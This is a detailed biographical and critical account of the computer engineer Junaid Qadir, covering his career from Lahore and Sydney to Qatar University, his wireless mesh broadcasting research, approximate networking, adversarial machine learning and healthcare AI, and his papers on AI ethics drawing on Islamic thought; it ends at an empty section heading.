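# Junaid Qadir: his career, research and views on AI

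## Education, university posts and honours

Junaid Qadir is a Pakistani computer engineer and Professor of Computer Engineering at Qatar University in Doha. He studied in Lahore and Sydney, taught at two universities in Pakistan, and spent the first part of his career on wireless networks. He now works mostly on AI. *Professor Junaid Qadir*, a profile by Qatar's main public healthcare provider, Hamad Medical Corporation, lists his core interests as human-centred AI, AI ethics, engineering education, and the use of AI in teaching and healthcare. Human-centred AI is AI that is designed around human needs, that people can understand, and that someone can be held responsible for.

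Much of this work relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples, such as thousands of labelled X-rays, rather than from a programmer. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has also written a good deal about language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots.

### Lahore and Sydney

Qadir earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the University of Engineering and Technology (UET) in Lahore in 2000. He then worked in the networking industry for around four years, on some of Pakistan's largest data networks. His employers included the Pakistan Internet Exchange, part of the telephone company PTCL, and the National Telecommunication Corporation, which runs communications for the government.

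He completed his doctorate at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney in May 2008, with a thesis on broadcasting in wireless mesh networks, whose nodes pass data to one another by radio so that few of them need a cable. Some accounts of his career give the field of his doctorate as computer engineering. Others, including his recent profiles and *Dr. Junaid Qadir*, the staff page of his second Pakistani employer, Information Technology University, give it as computer science and engineering. The difference is probably unimportant, since he did the work in UNSW's School of Computer Science and Engineering and "computer engineering" describes the same degree more narrowly.

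The records of his scholarships are harder to reconcile. Information Technology University lists a 2002 "split PhD" scholarship from the Higher Education Commission (HEC), the government body that funds and regulates Pakistan's universities, and an Australian Postgraduate Award for 2006 to 2008. But in *Localized Minimum-Latency Broadcasting in Multi-radio Multi-rate Wireless Mesh Networks*, Qadir, Chou and colleagues (2008) acknowledged a University Postgraduate Award from UNSW, as well as a scholarship from the HEC and the National University of Sciences and Technology (NUST) in Islamabad.

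The 2008 acknowledgement and the later list agree well enough on the Pakistani scholarship. The 2002 date is early, since Qadir was still working in industry then, but a scholarship can be awarded before the studies it pays for. The two sources differ on the Australian scholarship. The federal government paid for Australian Postgraduate Awards and UNSW paid for its own, so these were separate grants. He may have held both in turn, or whoever compiled the later list may have written down the more familiar name. The 2008 acknowledgement is the better evidence, because Qadir co-wrote it at the time.

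In the same note, the authors credited the Australian Research Council with funding the wider UNSW project, AIOLOS, and said the research was continuing in an alliance sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence. They presented the paper at WoWMoM, an IEEE conference on wireless and mobile networks. One of Qadir's papers, very likely this one, made the best-paper shortlist there that year.

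### NUST and ITU

After Sydney he went to NUST, the university that had shared in his scholarship. According to Information Technology University, he spent more than seven years at NUST's School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science before December 2015, so he would have started around the time he finished his doctorate. He was an assistant professor and directed the Cognet lab, part of an internet technology centre that NUST ran with PTCL and the American network-equipment maker Cisco.

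Qadir became an associate editor of the journal *IEEE Access* in 2014 and of *IEEE Communications Magazine* in 2015. In 2015 he also led an *IEEE Access* special section on AI in networking and an *IEEE Communications Magazine* feature topic on wireless technologies for development.

In December 2015 he moved to the Information Technology University (ITU) of Punjab, in Lahore. *Endorsements by Junaid Qadir*, a page on Plaudit, where researchers endorse one another's papers, lists him at ITU as associate professor and then professor, without dates. He directed the IHSAN Lab, whose name is an Arabic word for excellence or doing good. DeepAI's *Junaid Qadir* also gives the name as an acronym for ICTD, Human Development, Systems, Big Data Analytics and Networks. ICTD, more often called ICT4D, is the use of information and communication technology for development in poorer regions. While in Lahore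 he was also an affiliate researcher of the Network for Development Lab at the University of Cambridge, and he later chaired ITU's electrical engineering department.

### The move to Qatar

The latest firm date for Qadir in Lahore is 30 November 2020, when the organisers of ICOSST, a conference on open-source software, posted *Dr. Junaid Qadir* (2020). It describes him as director of the IHSAN Lab and chairperson of electrical engineering at ITU. His interests were still computer networks, applied machine learning, ICT4D and engineering education.

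The first sign of Qadir's link to Qatar is *Toward accountable human-centered AI*, a paper he wrote with Mohammad Qamar Islam and Ala Al-Fuqaha on holding AI systems and their makers to account. Emerald published it with a 2021 copyright date, and the Qatar National Research Fund paid for the work. Its record at Hamad bin Khalifa University in Doha lists two outside affiliations, Qatar University and ITU, but doesn't match them to names. Al-Fuqaha worked at Hamad bin Khalifa University, so the Qatar University affiliation belongs to Qadir or Islam, and more likely to Qadir, the corresponding author.

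*Privacy-preserving artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Khalid, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023), a later paper submitted in December 2022, confirms the post by listing Qadir by name at Qatar University. He therefore moved between the end of November 2020 and December 2022, probably before the end of 2021.

He kept his ties with Lahore. Two of his co-authors on the privacy paper, Nazish Khalid and Adnan Qayyum, worked at ITU, which now lists him as adjunct faculty, meaning a part-time or associated teacher. Below that listing, an older biography still calls him a full professor there and director of the IHSAN Lab. The biography mentions a 2020 award, and the list of papers beneath it stops in February of that year, so only the adjunct listing indicates his present position.

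### Honours

The IEEE is the main international association of electrical and electronics engineers, and the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is its counterpart in computing.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Best University Teacher Award | Higher Education Commission of Pakistan |
| 2014 | Senior Member | IEEE |
| 2020 | Ethics in AI research award, Asia Pacific | Facebook Research |
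| 2020 | Senior Member | ACM |
| 2020–2026 | Distinguished Speaker | ACM |
| 2023 | Engineering in Medicine and Biology Prize Paper Award | IEEE |
| 2023 | Literati Outstanding Paper Award | Emerald Publishing |
| 2024 | Dean's Award for Excellence in Research | Qatar University College of Engineering |
| 2025 | Dean's Award for Service | Qatar University College of Engineering |
| 2025–2026 | Distinguished Lecturer | IEEE Education Society |

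Most of this information comes from two profiles, one from Hamad Medical Corporation and the other the IEEE Education Society's *Junaid Qadir*. They agree on every item, but their wording is so similar that they must come from the same text, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the details are correct.

The teaching award is the highest national honour for university teachers in Pakistan. Qadir was first nominated in 2011 and won on his second nomination, so his interest in how engineers learn long predates ChatGPT. According to Information Technology University, he was one of only two nominees in each round from NUST, which had more than 15 colleges.

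The Facebook award is the best documented of these honours. In December 2019 the company, with a governance centre at the University of Hong Kong and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, invited proposals for research on AI ethics that would draw on local traditional knowledge and regional points of view. Meta Research's *Facebook announces award recipients of the Ethics in AI Research Initiative* (2020) lists eight winning projects, including Qadir's "Culturally informed pro-social AI regulation and persuasion framework". His partner on the project was Amana Raquib of the Institute of Business Administration in Karachi. Geo News' *Pakistani scholars among winners of Facebook award for research in AI ethics* (2020) reported that week that they meant to propose a framework for Pakistan and the Muslim world. The call was for independent academic research, but Facebook was paying for ideas about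 how to regulate its own kind of product, which is relevant when reading the resulting work.

Neither profile names the papers that won the two 2023 prizes. *Toward accountable human-centered AI* probably won the Emerald prize. A journal's editors choose the winner from the previous year's work, according to the University of Illinois' *Kenfield Awarded Outstanding Paper in the 2023 Emerald Literati Awards* (2023), about an Illinois librarian who won the same award. Qadir's paper fits because it belongs to the 2022 volume of Emerald's *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society*, despite its 2021 copyright. Another paper in that journal, which he wrote with the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub on crash decisions by self-driving cars, belongs to the 2023 volume, too late for the prize.

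*Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2021) is a plausible candidate for the paper that won the IEEE prize. It surveys the security of medical machine learning and appeared in *IEEE Reviews in Biomedical Engineering*, a journal of the IEEE's engineering in medicine and biology society. Other researchers have cited it more than 450 times. The match is still a guess, because Qadir has written other papers on medicine.

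The ACM appointment began in 2020 as a three-year term and was later extended to 2026, when the IEEE lectureship also ends. Both are speaking roles. IEEE senior membership is a grade rather than a prize, and fewer than 8% of members held it, according to Information Technology University. The university also credits him with a share in three best-paper awards at smaller conferences in 2018 and 2019, for work on identifying Quran reciters by voice, predicting students' grades early, and detecting intrusions in sensor networks.

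### Counting the papers

By his employers' and hosts' totals, his output has grown quickly, from more than 100 peer-reviewed articles on the old ITU page to more than 150 on the conference page of November 2020 and more than 250 now. The count is lower in DBLP, an index of computing literature, where his entry (*Junaid Qadir 0001*) listed 141 journal items and 72 conference papers in February 2026, or 213 together. It also listed 117 preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), but many of those are earlier versions of the published papers. For example, a dataset of road images for self-driving cars is listed both as a 2023 preprint and as a 2025 journal article.

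A gap of about forty papers is not suspicious, because DBLP covers only computing and Qadir has also published on construction waste and humanitarian relief, in journals that DBLP is unlikely to include. Still, not everything in the total may have been peer-reviewed. Information Technology University's list of his journal papers includes several guest editorials, one of them twice, and the 141 journal items at DBLP include a correction to one of the others.

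DBLP lists 68 journal and conference items by Qadir from the start of 2023 to February 2026. He is the sole author of only two, both about generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in engineering education. He wrote the rest with others, sometimes a dozen or more, so he put his name to the opinions in those papers but may not have written the sentences that express them.

Several other researchers share Qadir's name. DBLP distinguishes him from two of them, a geographer at the University of Kashmir and a member of the electronics department at Quaid-i-Azam University in Islamabad. The easiest to confuse with him is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Genoa, described on the personal page *Dr. Junaid Qadir*. This researcher also holds a doctorate, publishes in *IEEE Access*, and works on wireless sensor networks, including underwater ones, a subject on which the Qatar professor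 co-wrote a paper in 2018. Örebro University in Sweden also lists a postdoctoral researcher named Junaid Qadir, whose interests in underwater sensor networks and mobile edge computing overlap closely enough with the Genoa researcher's to suggest that he is the same person in a later job. The professor's ORCID number, 0000-0001-9466-2475, is a permanent researcher identifier that distinguishes his papers from the others'.

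## From wireless networks to machine learning and its risks

### Getting a message across a mesh

In his doctoral research, Qadir tried to reduce broadcast latency, the time a message from one node of a wireless mesh network takes to reach all the others. The nodes usually sit on rooftops or lamp posts, so a live video of a local football match, for example, has to travel from roof to roof. He worked on the problem with Chun Tung Chou of UNSW and Archan Misra, then at IBM, and later also with Joo Ghee Lim, a fellow doctoral student.

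This is harder over radio than over cables. A node can send fast over a short range or slowly over a long one, because a faster signal is harder to decode once distance has weakened it. One transmission reaches every neighbour in range, which saves time, but it can go no faster than the neighbour with the worst reception can receive. Nodes close together also interfere with each other if they use the same channel at once. Wireless networks at the time usually avoided choosing a rate for each transmission by broadcasting everything at the lowest one.

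In a 2008 algorithm by Qadir and colleagues, a node stops serving a neighbour directly if a relay can do it faster. For example, an 8,000-bit message sent directly to a distant node at 1 megabit per second (Mbps) takes 8 milliseconds. If a node in between can receive and forward it at 11 Mbps, each hop takes about 0.73 ms. The two hops together take about 1.45 ms, which is more than five times as fast, ignoring overhead and interference. With hops at 2 Mbps, the relayed message would also take 8 ms, so the relay would gain nothing.

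Sending the same message twice can even reduce the total delivery time. Chou, Misra and Qadir (2006), in *Low-Latency Broadcast in Multirate Wireless Mesh Networks*, gave an example with five nodes in a line. The source can reach one neighbour at 11 Mbps but the other only at 1 Mbps. A transmission takes 1 unit of time at 11 Mbps and 11 units at 1 Mbps. If each node may send only once, the source has to use the low rate for both neighbours, and the last node gets the message after 33 units. If the source may send twice, it first sends at the high rate to the fast neighbour, which starts passing the message down the longer branch. At time 12 the source sends again at the low rate to the other neighbour, and the last node has the message after 23 units.

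This trick made little difference. In simulations of 100 random layouts in an area of 1 km², only two needed a node to send twice, and latency in those two fell by 10%.

Choosing the right rates mattered much more. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best schedule in reasonable time for every large network, and the group used a shortcut. Starting from the source, their program considers each node that already has the message and each rate that node could use. It multiplies the rate by the number of new nodes the transmission would reach, and picks the transmission with the highest product. For example, reaching 3 new nodes at 11 Mbps scores 33, which beats reaching 20 at 1 Mbps. The program repeats this until it has covered every node, then orders the transmissions so they don't interfere.

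### Which rate is best

The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing rates without knowing where the nodes will be. If nodes are spread evenly, the number that a transmission reaches depends on the area it covers. A rate *r* with range *d* should therefore be efficient when *r* × π*d*², the rate multiplied by the area, is large. Suppose a higher rate halves the range. Each transmission then covers a quarter of the area, so four are needed. Even if they have to be sent one after another, the higher rate finishes sooner if it is more than four times as fast.

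Chou, Qadir and colleagues (2007), in *Advances and challenges with data broadcasting in wireless mesh networks*, worked out the product for a commercial Wi-Fi card:

| Rate (Mbps) | Range (m) | Area covered (km²) | Rate × area (Mbps·km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 1.17 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 396 | 0.493 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 304 | 0.290 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 183 | 0.105 | 1.9 |
| 54 | 76 | 0.0181 | 1.0 |

The best rate is in the middle. At 54 Mbps the range is so short that the fastest rate scores below the slowest.

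To see whether better hardware would change this, they repeated the calculation with the Shannon capacity, the highest rate that a noisy channel can carry in theory:

*R* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR × (*d*₀/*d*)ⁿ)

Here *B* is the bandwidth, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at a reference distance *d*₀, and *n* describes how steeply the signal weakens with distance. As distance increases, the area at first grows faster than the rate falls, but if *n* is above 2, the rate eventually falls faster than the area grows. Their product therefore peaks at a rate per hertz of bandwidth that depends only on *n*. For *n* = 4, the value in a standard model of outdoor radio, that rate is about 2.3 bits per second per hertz. Faster radios will therefore not make the highest rate the best one for broadcasting. Designers still need some slow transmissions, because a fast one may not reach an isolated node.

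The group tested its methods only in simulation. The 2006 study used 100 random layouts for each network size from 30 to 100 nodes, with one radio per node and a perfect central scheduler. Choosing among several rates cut latency to between a third and a fifth of its level when using only the lowest rate. In a simulation of ordinary Wi-Fi, where nodes compete for the channel, Chou and colleagues found a gain of about three to four times. In their conclusions, they described the gain as "almost sixfold", which is more than the article's results support.

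A node with several radios, each on its own channel, can send to different neighbours at once. In *Minimum Latency Broadcasting in Multiradio, Multichannel, Multirate Wireless Meshes*, Qadir, Chou and colleagues (2009) found that using three or four radios lowered latency by about 30–40% compared with good single-radio methods, again with a perfect scheduler. They also found that a method of assigning channels that suits messages between two nodes can be poor for broadcasts. Spreading the radios over more channels reduces interference, but fewer neighbours then hear each transmission.

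Their best algorithm lost its speed advantage over simpler methods when they broadcast 100 packets in a row over simulated Wi-Fi. With a new packet every 5 ms, the simpler methods were quicker, because the best algorithm's extra simultaneous transmissions caused collisions. It still delivered a larger share of the packets. The loss of speed is awkward for research aimed at television and video, which are sent as streams of packets.

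Most of these algorithms also needed a central computer that knew the whole network. In the 2008 algorithm, each node used only information about nodes up to two hops away. In simulated networks with three radios per node, its latency was practically the same as that of the best central method and about half that of the group's earlier decentralised method, which didn't exploit the extra radios.

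It is unclear how this would have worked on real rooftops. Chou and colleagues said they were looking for principles rather than practical protocols, and they left links that lose packets and simultaneous broadcasts for later work.

### Cognitive radio and cheap access

At NUST, Qadir extended his work on the broadcasting problem to cognitive radio, often with Adeel Baig. A cognitive radio senses which frequencies are free and adapts its transmissions to them. Routes are harder to plan in these networks because a frequency's licensed owner can return at any moment and a working link can disappear. This also makes learning from experience useful. In 2013 Qadir posted a long survey, as sole author, on using AI to choose routes in such networks. Kok-Lim Alvin Yau became a regular co-author on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

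Other surveys from these years covered programmable wireless networks, sending data over several paths at once, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as intended. Qadir at first saw AI as another tool for running networks.

After moving to ITU, Qadir worked more on affordable access for poorer regions. He co-wrote papers on using unused television frequencies for rural internet and on giving weather forecasts to farmers with limited literacy. In *"Resource Pooling" for Wireless Networks* (2016), a note that was not peer reviewed, Qadir, Sathiaseelan and colleagues looked to resource sharing for solutions for the developing world. Pooling makes several connections behave like one, so spare capacity in one place can take over load from another.

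"Approximate networking", which Qadir developed with Arjuna Sathiaseelan and Liang Wang of Cambridge, was the broadest of these ideas. It starts from the premise that fast, reliable service at all times costs too much for most of the world. In *Approximate Networking for Global Access to the Internet for All (GAIA)* (2016), Qadir, Sathiaseelan and colleagues reported that 34% of households in developing countries had internet access, and 7% in the least developed ones. Drawing on a survey of 51 countries, they put the average price of fixed broadband at 40% of a person's monthly income and mobile broadband at 12%, against a United Nations target of around 5%. They argued for accepting lower quality where this makes service affordable, and for choosing what to give up according to local needs.

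Some of the savings come from accepting lower reliability. Operators often promise that a network will work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year and requires a lot of spare equipment. A village network that is allowed to fail for an hour a week can do without much of that equipment. Base stations can sleep when idle, which saves power but may delay messages. Where there is no permanent link, a vehicle can carry stored data between village and town, which works for email but not for phone calls. Ordinary internet protocols discard packets that contain errors, but one called UDP-Lite can check only part of a packet, so slightly damaged video can still get through.

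Qadir and Jon Crowcroft, another Cambridge computer scientist, had a different motive for the version they wrote together. In *Taming Limits with Approximate Networking*, Qadir, Sathiaseelan and colleagues (2016) expected oil to run short and rich countries to decline along with their energy supply. They cited a study that put the peak of world oil production no later than 2016. Production has since gone higher, so the timing was wrong, but the case for cheaper access doesn't depend on it.

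A more serious weakness is that approximate networking was never much more than a framework. Its proponents said themselves that the individual techniques were already familiar. The proponents also relied on the rule of thumb that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects, without measuring whether this holds for networks. *Taming Limits* lists as open questions how to tell whether an approximation is working and how to stop one user's savings from harming everyone else.

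Another objection, a political one, is that a cheaper tier for the poor may become permanent. Qadir and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that "good enough" should mean affordable designs built from scratch, not stripped-down copies of expensive ones. But they still proposed a tiered internet, and a better design doesn't ensure that anyone moves up a tier. The idea seems to have had little influence. The university record for a later journal version, *Approximate networking for universal internet access* by Qadir, Sathiaseelan and colleagues, shows two citations in Scopus.

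### When the turn to AI came

The titles in DBLP show that his subject changed gradually. The table below puts each of the 141 journal items, including editorials and one correction, into one category based on its title. "Networks" covers building, running, securing or studying communication networks, cloud systems and connected devices, even where the method is machine learning. "AI and data" covers machine learning itself, including attacks on it, as well as AI ethics and the use of AI or data analysis in other fields. "Other" covers everything else, such as blockchain and virtual worlds.

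| Period | Networks | AI and data | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2016–2018 | 23 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 2019–2020 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 24 |
| 2021–February 2026 | 12 | 50 | 13 | 75 |

The first two titles outside networking appeared in 2016, one on big data in construction and one on predicting which customers will leave a company. Eight of the 23 network titles from 2016–2018 also mention a learning method or another AI technique, so the change was more gradual than the table suggests.

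Qadir turned to AI before he moved to Qatar. Six of his ten journal items from 2020 are about AI and data, and he was still in Lahore at the end of that November. The count depends on a few debatable classifications. It would rise to eight if two editorials on intelligent methods for connected devices were counted as AI, or fall to five if a paper on attacks against self-managing networks were counted as networking. Either way, at least half of that year's journal items were on AI, and most of the research must have been done before the publication dates. In Qatar, this work mainly grew in volume, from 10 titles in two years to 50 in just over five.

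His co-authors changed along with his subject, and this change also began in Lahore. Siddique Latif and Muhammad Usama first published with him in 2017, and Adnan Qayyum in 2018. Latif worked with him especially on recognising emotion in speech, Usama on machine learning in networks, and Qayyum on security and medical images. Ala Al-Fuqaha, later his co-author on accountable AI, had already worked with him on a 2017 survey of machine learning for networking.

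### Attacks, big data and medicine

Qadir's interest in the risks of AI also grew out of networking. In 2017 he, Latif, Usama and Farrukh Pervez posted a paper that presented AI as an "enabler" of networks that manage themselves. A year later Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha published a paper on attacks against such networks. If a controller learns from measurements, someone who can influence those measurements may be able to influence its decisions.

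His group soon spent much of its time on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs or data made to mislead a learned model, and of defences against them. Five of the ten conference papers that DBLP lists for him in 2019 are about it, and their targets include programs for sorting internet traffic and detecting intruders. Later papers covered self-driving vehicles and fake-news detectors. By 2024 he and Al-Fuqaha had also co-written, with others, a survey of beneficial uses for the same techniques, subtitled "Reframing the Adversary as an Ally".

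His work on development took a similar course. In 2016 he and Andrej Zwitter co-wrote two papers with others on what big data could do for development and for crisis response. In 2019 they joined Latif, Qayyum, Usama and Muhammad Shahzad in writing "Caveat Emptor", Latin for "let the buyer beware", on the risks of using big data for human development. For example, a map of poverty based on phone records will miss people who are too poor to own a phone, and an aid agency that relies on it may send help to the wrong place.

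In a survey of healthcare security posted in 2020, Qayyum, Qadir, Muhammad Bilal and Al-Fuqaha applied the same concern to medicine. A medical model can go wrong at many points between the first scan and the doctor's decision, and patients' privacy is at risk throughout. The scanner may add noise, or the patients in the data may differ from those the hospital will treat. The people who label the images may make mistakes, and someone with access to the training data could corrupt it. Once the model is in use, a new machine or a new group of patients can make it less accurate without anyone noticing, and a deliberately altered input can mislead it.

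No single safeguard covers all of these risks. For example, checking the labels doesn't protect against an altered scan, and encrypting the records doesn't correct a model that was trained on the wrong patients. The survey came out almost three years before ChatGPT, so it reflects concerns from before hospitals had to think about chatbots.

Qadir's later medical papers address several of these weak points separately. A 2023 paper on recognising surgical tools in video deals with noisy data. To protect privacy, he and his co-authors tried diagnosing COVID-19 with federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and shares only the resulting updates. Another paper, on eye disease in diabetics, has the model estimate its own uncertainty, which could show a doctor when to take a second look.

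In 2025 Qadir co-wrote a proposal for governing healthcare AI over its whole life cycle, with the Gulf states as a model for other countries. He also co-wrote a paper that year on a generative AI system that reads referrals for suspected bowel cancer to speed up diagnosis. Bilal is a co-author of that paper and of much of the work on surgery.

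## His case for AI ethics that draws on Islamic thought

In September 2018, while he was at ITU in Lahore, Qadir and M. Suleman drew on their experience with a course to write one of his earliest papers on ethics, "Teaching Ethics, (Islamic) Values and Technology," for a computer engineering conference. Qadir and colleagues later cited it as an example of an ethics syllabus that includes diverse value systems alongside secular frameworks. Islamic values seem to have been only one part of the course, which fits the brackets in the title.

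He has since worked on the subject mainly with specialists in ethics or law, including Amana Raquib, his partner on the Facebook award; the legal scholars Ezieddin Elmahjub and Barry Solaiman; and Mohammed Ghaly, who studies Islamic ethics. Qadir is the first author of only one of the four main papers, so some of the arguments are probably more his co-authors' than his.

### Holding AI and its makers to account

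*Toward accountable human-centered AI*, a paper Qadir led, makes a secular case. It begins with the harms of AI: biased results, models that attackers can fool, decisions that nobody can explain, the environmental impact of large models, and companies that profit from watching their users.

They then question the view that technology is neutral and that only its users are to blame. If a product's design can push people's behaviour in unexpected directions, its engineers share responsibility for the outcome. They don't expect ethics guidelines to enforce that responsibility, because technology companies write many of the guidelines, most have no authority to enforce them, and standards are likely to slip when money is at stake.

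They recommend models whose decisions people can understand, regulation, full disclosure, combining human and artificial intelligence, and more diverse developers and data. For example, a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs may miss cancers on dark skin if its training images show mostly pale skin. A datasheet, which documents what is in a dataset and how it was collected, would show the imbalance. A model card, which reports how well a model works for different groups, would show the missed cancers. A hospital could then refuse to buy the program before it harmed a patient.

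But disclosure doesn't oblige the hospital to act on what it reads, so much depends on regulation. Qadir and his co-authors favour an idea from the researchers Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, an international AI organisation that would start with non-binding standards. This is awkward, since they had just called the field of AI ethics "toothless" for relying on voluntary rules. They answer that states won't give a new body control of sensitive matters such as weapons, and that voluntary standards can become law later. They are probably right about states, but nothing in the plan ensures that the standards will become law. The paper surveys other people's proposals and doesn't test any of them.

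### Virtues and the aims of Islamic law

The fullest version of the religious argument is *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022), which Raquib, its first author, wrote with Channa, Zubair and Qadir. It builds on her earlier book about technology and the maqāṣid, the higher objectives that Islamic legal theory ascribes to the law. She complains in the University of Notre Dame's *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on ‘Islam and Postmodern Technology’* that people often pursue innovation for its own sake, with no moral tradition to guide them.

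The joint paper starts from the same complaint, that people who work on AI ethics spend too much time on how to use a system and too little on why anyone should build it. People develop patience and compassion partly by doing difficult things, so convenience is not always good for them. If a family has a robot look after a grandmother, for example, she may be perfectly safe, but her grandchildren lose a chance to learn how to care for someone.

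Their next premise is that the usual approaches can't answer the "why" question. By 2019 there were at least 84 sets of AI principles. Many mention fairness and transparency, but organisations interpret these words differently, and most of the guidelines are not legally binding.

Qadir and his co-authors also reject utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefit. They argue that this approach needs an agreed measure of benefit, and that whoever calculates the benefit brings their own bias. The effects of AI are also hard to predict, and by the time they are clear it may be too late to undo them. Training AI to follow people's preferences doesn't solve the problem either, because people can prefer things that are wrong.

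The authors give Kant's ethics of duty much less attention. They say that it has problems of its own, and that both it and utilitarianism lack an intention of virtue and goodness. The second criticism is odd, because Kant held that only a good will is good without qualification. The case against duty-based ethics is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

Qadir and his co-authors turn to virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than from rules or consequences. They build on philosopher Shannon Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues*, which describes 12 virtues for a technological age, including honesty, self-control and humility. They broadly agree with her approach but think she says too little about human nature and the purpose of the virtues. For example, an honest and humble engineer may still not know whether to build a face-recognition system for the police.

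The maqāṣid are meant to supply that purpose. In the classical list, the law protects five things: religion, life, intellect, progeny and property. The law also ranks benefits in three levels: essentials first, then needs, then enhancements, which make life better but people can do without. For Qadir and his co-authors, the maqāṣid set out what people should aim for, and the virtues make people willing and able to pursue it.

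In practice, a company would judge a project at every stage by whether it harms any of the five, rather than by its profits. Preventing harm would come before gaining benefits, and the good of the community before that of an individual. Another principle, "blocking the means", forbids anything that looks acceptable in itself but can lead to a serious wrong.

Raquib and Qadir discussed these ideas with religious scholars, AI professionals and policy experts at a conference they helped convene in Lahore in December 2021. The participants agreed on 12 points, including that principles alone are not enough and that countries need national and international institutions to keep big technology companies in check. Facebook paid for the conference through the 2020 award. The organisers described the money as an unrestricted gift and said that sponsors had no influence on the agenda. The paper is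 critical of Facebook and describes its personalised news feed as a serious threat to elections.

### A program that diagnoses disease

The paper's clearest example is medical diagnosis. Protecting life is an essential, while diagnosing a disease faster is only an enhancement. A hospital should therefore not use AI just to work faster if it puts patients at significantly more risk than a human doctor would.

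Suppose doctors miss a certain cancer in 100 of every 1,000 patients who have it, and a program misses it in 120 but costs half as much. The ranking rules out the program, however large the saving. This objection would not apply if the program missed only 80.

Now suppose that the program misses 120 patients but gives the other 880 their results six weeks sooner, and that 50 more of them survive as a result. The ranking can't settle the matter, because life is at stake on both sides, so the hospital has to estimate the deaths and compare them. The authors distrust this kind of calculation in utilitarianism.

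Their partial reply is that their method judges consequences by the five objectives, not by any individual's idea of benefit. This deals with the complaint about bias, at least for people who accept the objectives, but it doesn't make the consequences any easier to predict.

The authors are stricter about AI in courts. Some American judges see a computer-generated score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the authors would prohibit such systems because a wrong sentence could ruin a life. But judges also pass wrong sentences without a computer, so it would be fair to compare the two, as the authors did with the medical program and a human doctor. They make a better argument when they cite evidence of racial bias in one of these tools, COMPAS, which rated many black defendants as riskier than others with similar or worse records.

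Their remarks on self-driving cars are harder to defend. Supporters say the cars would prevent accidents. The authors reply that this is not certain, and that society also needs drivers to learn responsibility and empathy, since people without self-control may instead kill someone away from the road. But they give no evidence that driving improves anyone's character. Even if it does, they rank life as an essential themselves, so it is hard to see why drivers' moral training should outweigh lives saved on the road.

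### When a crash is unavoidable

Qadir's next paper on self-driving cars, *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (Elmahjub and Qadir, 2023), is about what a car should do when it can't avoid a crash. He and Elmahjub accept that the cars could bring significant economic and environmental benefits, but they think Western ideas have dominated the debate about crashes, although people from many cultures will use the cars.

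In the standard example, a car can't stop in time for five people in the road. It can stay on course and kill them, or swerve and kill one person on the pavement. Elmahjub and Qadir approach such choices through maṣlaḥa, the Islamic legal concept of human good. They find support among classical jurists for two views of how to preserve life. One, close to consequentialism, would favour swerving because one death is better than five. The other is close to deontology, in which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and could forbid killing someone who was in no danger.

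Elmahjub and Qadir conclude that both views belong to the Islamic tradition, which agrees with Western ethics in some respects and differs in others. Their conclusion is useful for the debate but less useful to a programmer, who has to give the car one instruction.

The rules in the paper with Raquib settle some versions of the problem. They forbid benefiting one person by putting others at risk, so a car shouldn't save its passenger by driving into people on the pavement. Choosing whether to save five strangers or one is harder. Putting the community before the individual seems to favour the five, but five people who happen to be crossing a road don't obviously count as "the community".

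Someone therefore has to choose between interpretations, and it is not clear who. Raquib, Qadir and their co-authors first promise "a strong consensus on the definition of well-being", but later acknowledge that the scriptures don't present a single view and that scholars disagree. Scholars even differ on the list of objectives, with some adding honour and others justice and freedom. The authors reply that Muslims can always return to a shared divine source to build consensus. A shared source gives people a common basis for argument, but they can still draw opposite conclusions from it.

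*Islamic virtue-based ethics* looks for one framework, whereas Elmahjub, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), argues for a pluralist approach in which welfare-based and duty-based readings of maṣlaḥa coexist. Under his approach, one Muslim could favour building AI infrastructure because it would do the most good, and another could refuse to let such calculations decide the matter. Pluralism seems to represent the tradition more fairly, but a regulator who has to approve or ban a system could find support for either decision.

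### Turning virtues into rules

Another difficulty is how to apply virtues in engineering. Raquib, Qadir and their co-authors want people, including designers, policymakers and users, to have the virtues, and aren't trying to build them into software. But they admit that developers have no complete, ready-made method for checking whether a project is ethical. They suggest adding the three levels of the maqāṣid to a scheme by Jessica Morley and colleagues, which applies five ethical principles at each stage of a project. They don't produce the combined version.

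The Yaqeen Institute, an American organisation for Islamic research, has since gone further. Its paper *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026; "fiqh" means Islamic jurisprudence) derives design rules from general aims. For example, the aim of protecting the intellect could mean that a generative AI system should support people's moral reasoning and not pretend to replace it. The design rule might then be that the system must state its limitations and refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. An engineer can test that rule, for example by asking the system 100 questions about divorce or inheritance and counting the referrals.

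AbuTaleb and colleagues are also clearer about who decides. They say that where Islamic law plainly prohibits something, nobody may weigh its benefits against its harms. In other cases, specialist scholars should weigh them with help from people who understand the technology, and non-specialists shouldn't draw conclusions from the method on their own. Scholars can still disagree with one another, and AbuTaleb and colleagues leave many individual cases open.

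AbuTaleb and colleagues agree with Raquib and Qadir that developers need good character, but they add legal liability. Islamic medical ethics held doctors liable for harm they could have foreseen, and AbuTaleb and colleagues want the same for AI developers. Liability matters because a virtuous engineer may work for a company that wants to release a product too early. Raquib and her co-authors also saw this problem and wanted economic and legal changes to support the virtues, but they gave less detail about how to hold a developer responsible.

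### Rules for healthcare

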